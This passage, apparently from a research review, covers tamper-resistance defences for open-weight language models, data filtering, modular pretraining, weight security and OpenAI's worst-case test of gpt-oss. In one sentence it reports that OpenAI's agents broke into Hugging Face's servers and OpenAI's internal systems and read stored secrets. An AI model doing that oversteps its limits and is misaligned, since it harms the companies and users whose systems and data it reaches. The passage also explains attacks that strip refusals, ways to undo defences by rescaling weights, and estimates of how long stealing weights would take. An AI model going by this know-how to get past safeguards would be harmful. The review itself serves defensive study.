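Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two larger models without added defences, with 30 trials per search. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Of the two larger models, the team tried jailbreak-tuning only on Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.88, about the same as the smaller Qwen model. The larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones, but these tests did not show whether any of the defences would work better on a larger model.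 The study examined only safeguards that work by refusal, so it left out models whose developers had filtered hazardous material from the training data.

### Models trained to self-destruct

Fine-tuning a TAR-protected model on hazardous text tends to damage the model. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a defence designed to cause such damage. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier defences fail because an attacker who follows the gradient computed on harmful data can still lower the loss on that data. SEAM is meant to make following this gradient also ruin the model's general ability, which was also the aim of the self-destructing models of 2022.

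Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary data. A harmful step of size η changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_a. For a small step, the loss on ordinary data, ℓ_b, becomes approximately:

ℓ_b(θ − ηg_a) ≈ ℓ_b(θ) − η‖g_a‖‖g_b‖cos(g_a, g_b)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and harmful training also improves the model at ordinary tasks. If they point in opposite directions, the cosine is negative and every harmful step makes the model worse at them. SEAM therefore includes the cosine itself in the loss that the developer minimises:

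L_SEAM = L_unlearn + α·L_refuse + β·cos(g_a, g_b)

L_unlearn raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker has to take more steps and does more damage on the way. L_refuse is the ordinary training loss for refusing harmful requests, and α and β set the weight of each term.

Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives, which measure how the gradients change with the weights and are impractical to compute in full for a large model. Wang and colleagues instead compare the gradients at the current weights with those at slightly shifted weights. They prove an upper bound on the resulting error, and this bound shrinks as the shift gets smaller.

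In their own tests, weak attacks left the model with little harmful behaviour and strong attacks made it collapse, which they call a no-win situation for the attacker. However, they drew the attack examples from BeaverTails, the same dataset they had used to train the defence, but kept the individual examples separate. The loss also controls the two gradients only at the weights that training visits, so it doesn't guarantee that the gradients still point in opposite directions after an attacker's first few steps.

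In an outside test, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found much less protection when they applied SEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using different datasets for the defence and the attack. After fine-tuning on a mixture that was one-tenth harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 73.4% of test questions, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. TAR did better in the same test, at 50.4%, while RepNoise hardly differed from no defence, at 75.8%.

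### Attacks without fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues' main result is that an attacker may not need to fine-tune the model, because refusal training leaves most of its knowledge in place. They tested two well-known attacks that require little compute and no training, separately and together. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to questions from three collections, before any attack and after the more effective of the two.

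| Questions | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% to 85% | 2% to 73% | 5% to 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% to 97% | 0% to 96% | 4% to 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% to 97% | 1% to 93% | 29% to 33% |

In these figures, a question counted as a success if any of up to 96 variants of the attack obtained a harmful answer. Using only ten variants, chosen using a separate set of questions, still achieved on average 85% of the success rate of the full set.

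TAR's apparent advantage is uncertain. For the full search against TAR on HarmBench, the paper's main results give 33%, but another table gives 77%. In a further experiment with different BeaverTails questions and a different grader, the attack succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 98% against SEAM. TAR also greatly reduced the model's general knowledge, with an MMLU score of 47.4% compared with 68.0% for the undefended model.

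Kuo and colleagues then tried to fix the weakness by adding the more effective attack to TAR's training. That attack's success rate against TAR fell from 83% to 67%, and that of fine-tuning fell from 50.4% to 43.0%. The combination was the most balanced of the defences they tested, but it still failed on most questions when the attacker used the attack it had been trained against.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from ICML 2026, reports similar failures in three other models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard; SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers had introduced safety measures during pretraining; and Qwen3.5-9B, a newer open-weight model. Attacks that left the weights unchanged substantially increased the rate of harmful answers. The paper recommends that developers test prompts, internal representations and weights before releasing a model.

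For the defences in these two papers, the number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands can therefore be irrelevant. A model that withstood any amount of fine-tuning would still offer little security if an attacker could get the same answers more easily without it.

### Slowing the attacker's training

Many defences try to make harmful fine-tuning take longer, but their developers have rarely been able to prove that it must. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof and also proves that the guarantee has limits. Domenic Rosati, the lead author, also led the work on RepNoise.

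The first tests covered ten earlier defences at several learning rates. The table shows how many fine-tuning steps it took to score above 60% on WMDP-Bio, averaged over three seeds. The undefended model also needed some fine-tuning because it started at 48% in this test.

| Defence | Lowest learning rate | Five times higher | Thirty times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| Circuit breakers | 300 | 33 | 23 |
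| RMU | Not within 510 | 40 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not within 510 | 40 | 33 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware training | Not within 510 | 73 | 63 |
| TAR | Not within 510 | 126 | 66 |

At the lowest rate, a tester could truthfully report that TAR withstood 510 steps, but at the highest it lasted only 66.

To make training slow at every learning rate, the defence of Rosati and colleagues, SpecDef, increases the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Take a model with one weight w and the loss ℓ = (L/2)w², where L is the curvature. The gradient is Lw, so one step of training gives:

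w_new = (1 − ηL)w

If the learning rate η is greater than 2/L, each step carries w further from the minimum at zero, and training diverges. A real model has many weights, and high curvature in one direction forces the attacker to use a small learning rate in every direction. With enough curvature, any learning rate low enough to avoid divergence is too low for the updates to be useful.

SpecDef does this without changing the model's answers. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure the stretching. SpecDef multiplies some of the largest singular values by a factor α and adds a layer that cancels the change. With a single weight, the idea is simply:

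wx = (1/α) × (αw)x

Both sides give the same output, but the right-hand side contains a very large weight. Rosati and colleagues prove that large singular values raise the curvature, subject to conditions on how the layers align. They call such methods spectral because a matrix's singular values make up its spectrum.

The experiments changed 25 singular values in each of five layers of Llama-3.1-8B. With α at 10,000, attempts to restore unlearned biology knowledge diverged at all five learning rates and with every seed, while general benchmark scores hardly changed. Three curvature-aware optimisers did no better once α was large enough. However, a small α can speed up the attack, because it enlarges the gradients without making training diverge.

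SpecDef also blocks legitimate fine-tuning, which removes much of the reason for releasing a model's weights. Rosati and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows about the defence could undo it by combining the added layers with the originals. They had found a more general problem, so they did not try to hide the layers.

Suppose that M is the largest singular value in any of a defended model's weight matrices. They prove that an attacker who makes the model about k times larger, without changing its answers, can reduce that value to:

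M^(1/k)

If M is a million, doubling the model's size reduces M to a thousand, and tripling it reduces M to a hundred. The defender can increase α with almost no effort, but the attacker needs only a modest increase in model size to compensate. In a test on a 360-million-parameter model with every layer defended, restoring normal training required a model about four times larger when α was 100,000, and ten times larger when α was 10 million. In the slowest case, the average time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

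Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of training cannot provide a security guarantee. They argue that, under standard assumptions about how networks behave, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit, so their conclusion should apply to every defence that works by raising curvature. It does not apply to methods that remove knowledge from a model, because an attacker would then need more than fast training. They still see SpecDef as useful for preventing accidental loss of safeguards, and it may deter attackers with little skill or computing power. Against determined attackers, they suggest research on hardware checks and encryption, which could restrict who can run a model.

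## Filtering the training data instead

Most of the defences described so far start with a model that has already learned hazardous material, then try to suppress it or make it hard to reach. Data filtering keeps the material out of the training text, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether this protection holds up under fine-tuning. Their ICLR 2026 study provides the best evidence so far that a safeguard in the weights can withstand long attacks.

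### A keyword list and a classifier

The filter has two stages, a list of terms and a classifier. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract scientific terms from 15,231 papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set and discard terms with no bearing on biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled biology papers were in hazardous papers, which left 6,178 terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checked the rest and rejected those that appeared hazardous.

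On a labelled test set that included web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The list includes terms such as "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", which are common in ordinary medical writing. The classifier is meant to recover the harmless documents from those flagged. Building the filter and running both stages over all the training data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

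The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first phase used 500 billion tokens from web pages, and the second used 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific and instructional text. The team trained one of the models on unfiltered data. The "strong" filter used the keyword list alone and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the first phase and 9% of the second. The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 5%.

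| Test, before any attack | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, 868 robust questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The second test leaves the four answers out of the question and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each. On this test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They still scored above 25% on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes eliminate wrong options without knowing the subject. Circuit breakers applied to the unfiltered model worked slightly better than filtering on multiple choice and slightly worse without the options. Filtering therefore had no clear advantage until the researchers began changing the weights.

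### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breakers alone and with circuit breakers plus latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations during training to provoke unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway. They left TAR out of the comparison because of the computing power it requires and the damage that earlier testers had found.

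The main attack fine-tuned each model on the WMDP-Bio forget set for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs trained all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold improvement over the baselines. They observed no loss of unrelated ability from filtering. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but it quickly undid the circuit breakers.

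O'Brien and colleagues found no earlier study that had attacked a model of this size or larger with as many steps or as many distinct examples. But all four runs used the same learning rate, and the published curves show the average and spread of those runs. In the tests of RepNoise and TAR, changing the learning rate or picking the most damaging run often decided whether the defence held. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks could probably recover more.

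Stephen Casper, one of the paper's two lead authors, said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. In the paper, he and his co-authors are more cautious. They do not consider 10,000 steps of further training a large number in absolute terms, and think getting good training data may be a more serious obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and real hazardous material might be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. The researchers do not know how much of it an attacker would need.

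### Why missing knowledge costs more to restore

If unlearning suppresses many facts through one inhibitor, as Qian and colleagues think, an attacker has to disable it only once. Suppose that n unrelated facts are at stake, that disabling the inhibitor costs s, and that teaching the model one fact costs t. Roughly:

cost if the facts are suppressed ≈ s

cost if the facts are absent ≈ n × t

In Deeb and Roger's retraining tests, fine-tuning on some of the unlearned dates brought back others, which suggests that the model still held them. If a model had never learned the dates, the attacker would have to supply every one in the fine-tuning data. This also explains why fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge they lacked.

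However, facts in biology are related, so a model trained on general biology, which this filter is meant to let through, may need only a little more text to work out the rest. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) formalise this objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They construct a model whose internal features are all suited to a task but whose last layer ignores them. Its outputs contain no information about the correct answers, yet in one special case a single step of training restores the ability. The absence of information therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that an ability will be slow to recover.

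They also tested the models that O'Brien's team had released, which makes theirs an independent check. A transformer decides how strongly one token should draw on another by multiplying two vectors, a query q and a key k. Multiplying the query weights by a constant α and dividing the key weights by it changes nothing in the result:

(αq) · (k/α) = q · k

The model gives the same answers as before, but its gradients are different, so it learns faster or slower. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps, with three seeds.

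| Model | Accuracy on the questions used for training | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that the filtered models appear resistant only because of how their weights happen to be scaled. This goes further than the results allow. Accuracy on the training questions partly reflects memorisation, and on the other questions rescaling closed only about 60% of the gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model was also not rescaled for the comparison. The attack was short and used a basic optimiser and quiz questions, so it does not repeat the 10,000-step test on scientific papers. Still, O'Brien's team had not tried rescaling, which takes one pass over some of the weights and removed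 much of filtering's advantage in this attack.

### Filtered models from other groups

Independent evidence on filtering also comes from models trained without medical text, which serves as a safe substitute for hazardous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They either removed whole documents or replaced only the medical tokens with a placeholder. At the largest size, document filtering left the model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Token filtering left it no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Both effects grew with model size.

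Resistance to fine-tuning was less impressive. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical text and counted the tokens it needed to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model, using whichever learning rate got it there fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. The document-filtering result is an independent test of the kind of filtering O'Brien's team used, and it shows a much smaller advantage over unlearning than they found. Rathi and Radford developed token removal themselves, so that result is not independent.

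Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used a similar test and measured how much fine-tuning it took to undo each method. Their filter removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. They then tried adding suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. In the table, RMU was added to the filtered model, and the figures are millions of tokens of medical text.

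| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

The twentyfold improvement at the larger size is the developers' own result and needs outside testing. The figure for filtering alone, 100,000 tokens, is about one three-thousandth of what O'Brien's team used in their attack. Different definitions of recovery probably explain part of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and common vocabulary, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts. A claim that a filter withstands some number of tokens therefore means little unless we know what the attacker was trying to recover.

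Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences instead of words. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost only $47 to $79 in computing even for the largest model. Some of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, as do several of O'Brien's co-authors, but the experiments are separate.

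Larger models needed more fine-tuning for recovery, both in absolute terms and as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford, however, found that larger language models needed proportionally less. It is therefore unclear whether filtering becomes relatively more durable in frontier models.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in O'Brien's language models would cost under $100 if the attacker already has suitable data. This may be too low, because they take the 10,000 steps to be enough to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien's team describes them as an attack that the models resisted. But even a run several times longer would be cheap, so the protection would depend mostly on how hard the data are to get.

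### Retrieval and behaviour

Filtering removes information from a model's training data, but an attacker can supply that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers impaired this ability, and the combination also resisted some prompt attacks and attacks on internal activations better than filtering alone. But no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

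They note that an attacker who can find the right document could read it without the model's help, which limits what the model adds. The model could still help if it is better than the attacker at combining documents or applying them to a practical problem, but these questions did not test either ability. In closed deployment, the model's ability to use documents it is given can be useful, because a developer could connect it to a database of sensitive material for trusted customers only.

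The team also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false information about the hazardous subjects. This did not suppress biology knowledge further, and fine-tuning on the false documents often improved the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with the subject enough to help them guess.

Filtering seems to work worse for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which safety-trained models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts if toxic or otherwise harmful text had been filtered from their training data. When O'Brien's team attacked models from one of these studies with fine-tuning, the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant. They suggest that developers can filter out precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency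 such as complying with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge.

A developer would still want a filtered model to refuse questions on the removed subject instead of inventing answers. Rathi and Radford found that the results of training a model to do this depended on how its data was filtered. After the same refusal training, the model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

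### Scale and timing

Developers have to filter the data before training, so filtering can't repair a finished model. It adds little cost for a developer that is about to train a new model anyway, but one that has already trained a model would also have to pay to train it again. Each full training run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 processor-hours, and their computing contract for pretraining came to $476,000.

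O'Brien's models are also weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. It scored 53%, compared with about 70% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. None of the models had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A more capable model might infer more of the missing material from what the filter leaves in. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* counts filtering among the most durable defences available, but notes that research has not yet established which training content produces which capabilities. Several leading developers say they filter their pretraining data for hazardous content, but O'Brien's team found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result.

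### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach is to let the model learn the hazardous material but control where in the network it is stored. *Gradient Routing (2024)* introduced the basic method, which limits the parts of a network that each training example can change. In its simplest form, every weight has a mask m, set to 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not:

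θ_new = θ − η(m × ∇L)

If hazardous examples change only one region of the network, the developer can delete that region after training. All the results below come from the researchers who developed the methods.

*Beyond Data Filtering (2025)* applies a version called selective gradient masking to biology articles from Wikipedia. It reports a better trade-off than filtering between removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest, though masking requires more computing. The main attraction is that masking tolerates labelling errors. When a filter misses a hazardous document, the model can learn from it like any other text. With selective masking, very little information from unlabelled hazardous text leaked into the weights the developer would keep. The leakage measurements come from an artificial two-language test, so they may not carry over to a large and varied collection of text.

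Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. In their main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Virology text always trains the virology module, but trains the shared weights only half the time. Ordinary text trains the shared weights, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the model does not depend on which modules are present. Deleting the virology module then removes most of what the model learned about virology.

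Models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters closely matched separate models trained on filtered data. Because the developer can keep or delete each module, one training run could replace five filtered ones. After fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens of the missing subject, the models resisted recovery about as well as filtered models and much better than unlearned ones. Roland and colleagues describe this attacker as limited, and the attack used less than 0.2% as many tokens as O'Brien's longest attack. They expect partial recovery with more data or computing.

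Maiwald and colleagues point out that such methods can produce two versions of a model, one with the sensitive ability and one without. A developer could publish the second and keep the first on its own servers. The sensitive modules would then need the same protection from theft as any other closed weights.

These methods shape a model during pretraining, whereas *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control (2026)* tries to move a finished model's hazardous knowledge into removable parts. It uses mixture-of-experts models, which divide some layers into many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Selective gradient masking alone worked poorly, and the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the designated experts were removed. Adding two mechanisms, one to control which experts are active and another to control where the model sends hazardous text, reduced the remaining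 hazardous knowledge.

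## What weight security and closed deployment cover

Closed deployment prevents tampering only while outsiders can't access the weights, so developers have to guard the weights of every closed model, including the full version of a model published without its sensitive modules. Closed deployment doesn't prevent tampering with models that other developers have already published.

### What control of the server adds

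People who can only send text to a model can't delete parts of it, disturb its activations or fine-tune it on their own computers. But Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that many jailbreaks work on both open and closed models. Closed deployment therefore blocks the attacks that defeated RepNoise and TAR, but the developer still has to deal with hostile prompts.

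Besides filters and account controls, Dombrowski and colleagues list detectors that check a model's internal state for signs of scheming, and a second, trusted model that edits suspicious answers. The provider can also withdraw the model.

Anthropic used some of these powers in 2026. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company found people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The US government has also had a closed model withdrawn. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June. Nobody could have carried out the order if thousands of people had already downloaded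 the weights.

The same control can hinder legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face's investigators found that the safeguards on advanced closed models treated their reverse engineering as a suspected attack and blocked it. They used open-weight models instead. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

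### RAND's five security levels

All of this depends on preventing theft of the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) examined how to do that. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software and bribery to an armed break-in. They then defined five security levels according to the kind of attacker a system should probably withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

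| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, monitoring for unusual activity |
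| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the weights are in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

The hardware limits at SL4 take advantage of the model's size. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a thief who copies them over a network has to move a great deal of data:

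time to copy the weights = size of the weights / rate of outgoing data

A thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The experts disagreed sharply about limits on transfer speed. Some considered them very useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously hamper legitimate use.

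As with tamper-resistance, an attacker trying to steal weights needs only one route that works. Spending on software security does not protect against a bribed employee or a forgotten copy on a poorly protected machine. RAND's feasibility estimates for each method are for a single operation, so the overall risk grows with the number of attempts, as it did when testers repeated their attacks on TAR. However, a failed attempt to steal weights can alert the defenders, unlike a failed attack on a copy the attacker already holds.

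The levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them the way outsiders tested TAR. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of the requirements, but much work remains before a data centre meets them.

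### Where the leading developers stand

The AI evaluation organisation METR (2025) identifies weight security as a common element of the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The newest public account of security at Anthropic and OpenAI is second-hand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, from December 2026, relays a Financial Times story that security reviews had put both at or just below level three of a five-level scale. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places frontier companies broadly at RAND's SL3. If the reviews used RAND's scale or a similar one, these companies can probably stop criminals and most insiders but not a determined state.

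Their plans do not close this gap very convincingly. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated commentary, says only Anthropic had stated that it wanted to protect its weights from states, but doubts that it was on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous thresholds. Plans to improve security later are less reassuring if the developer no longer commits to pausing until the improvements are in place.

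Several security failures became public in 2026. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April through a contractor's access. They could use the model, but the account does not mention theft of its weights. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Vox report, describes a recording device in an OpenAI meeting room and an intrusion into Anthropic's internal messaging system that took less than 12 hours. OpenAI said it had no sign that the employee suspected of planting the device had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

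None of these reports confirms a theft of a frontier model's weights. RAND counts at least one earlier case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

The lack of a confirmed theft is fairly weak evidence of good security. Skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public. A developer may also be reluctant to announce a theft. Outsiders can download a defended open model and test its developers' claims, but they have no comparable way to check a company's security.

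The models have also become a possible source of breaches. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and were able to read 956 stored secrets. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but its examples are people. A company that gives capable agents access to its network now has to consider whether they could reach the weights.

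### Distillation and customer fine-tuning

A rival can copy some of a closed model's abilities by distillation, using only the answers the model gives customers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attacks, but the defence is to spot suspicious customers and limit their queries, and protecting the stored weights more strongly would not help. A company that distils a model decides what safeguards to put on the copy and whether to publish its weights.

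Know-how can leak as well. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the techniques and design knowledge that improve models, and proposes a separate set of five levels. These insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. A recording device in a meeting room might capture an insight that helps a competitor train a similar model, though it could not capture terabytes of weights.

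Fine-tuning services let customers change a closed model, although the altered copy stays on the developer's servers. The defences proposed for these services have so far given uneven protection, even against customers who use little harmful data and few training steps. Customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident.

### Models whose weights are already public

RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public. How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks.

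80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap between the best Chinese and American models at six and a half months. This figure compares countries rather than open and closed models, but most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. Moonshot, a Chinese company, concedes that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it claims better results than some of them in certain categories.

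A particular dangerous ability may reach open models earlier or later than the average lag. But if the lag stays near these estimates, closed deployment keeps a new ability out of open models for months, not years. Weight security can't lengthen that period if other developers reach the same ability independently and publish their weights.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are publicly available. A person who wants a model without refusals may therefore not need to tamper with one, because others have already done so. In October 2026 CBS News described the removal of safety constraints, often called abliteration, as a continuing weakness of open-weight models.

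Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure what this removal adds to the danger. They multiplied a model's accuracy on WMDP by the share of dangerous requests it complied with:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

A model with 70% accuracy that complies with 5% of requests scores 0.035. If someone removes its refusals and compliance rises to 95%, the score rises to 0.665. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores. In the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, the gap widened as models grew larger, because the larger models had more knowledge that users could reach once refusals were removed. The measure is crude, because a model that does well on WMDP and complies may still give poor instructions.

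Dombrowski and colleagues also reviewed the public safety reports of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They found no sign that these developers had thoroughly tested their models with the safeguards removed.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran such a test before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the models' refusals. They fine-tuned the larger of the two models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then asked whether the result was dangerous enough to justify keeping the weights private.

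The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of several million dollars or so, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. Most tests of tamper-resistance defences assume a much weaker attacker. The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it on specialist material, with access to web browsing.

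They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Result for gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better than o3 on one test, worse on the other three |
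| Biology tests by SecureBio, an outside group | About level with o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Slightly better than before fine-tuning, but within the margin of error and below o3 |
| Simulated networks to break into | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. In cybersecurity, the original model already answered the test questions without refusing. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which specialist training did not fix. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological risk from open models but would not significantly advance those models' capabilities. OpenAI considered this conclusion when it decided to publish the weights.

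OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see what difference the reduction made, Wallace and colleagues also compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same reduction. After both were trained to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology. Halving some ordinary biology data therefore had little visible effect, but this is weaker evidence about the stricter filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

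The test is useful because its result doesn't depend on whether the refusals can withstand tampering. If the fully attacked model is still not dangerous, the developer can publish it without trusting a defence. If it is dangerous, the developer has a reason to keep the weights closed, whatever its refusal scores. The choice of comparison model matters because a model that scores below a closed model could still be too dangerous to publish if the closed model is above the High threshold. Scoring below o3 was reassuring because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold.

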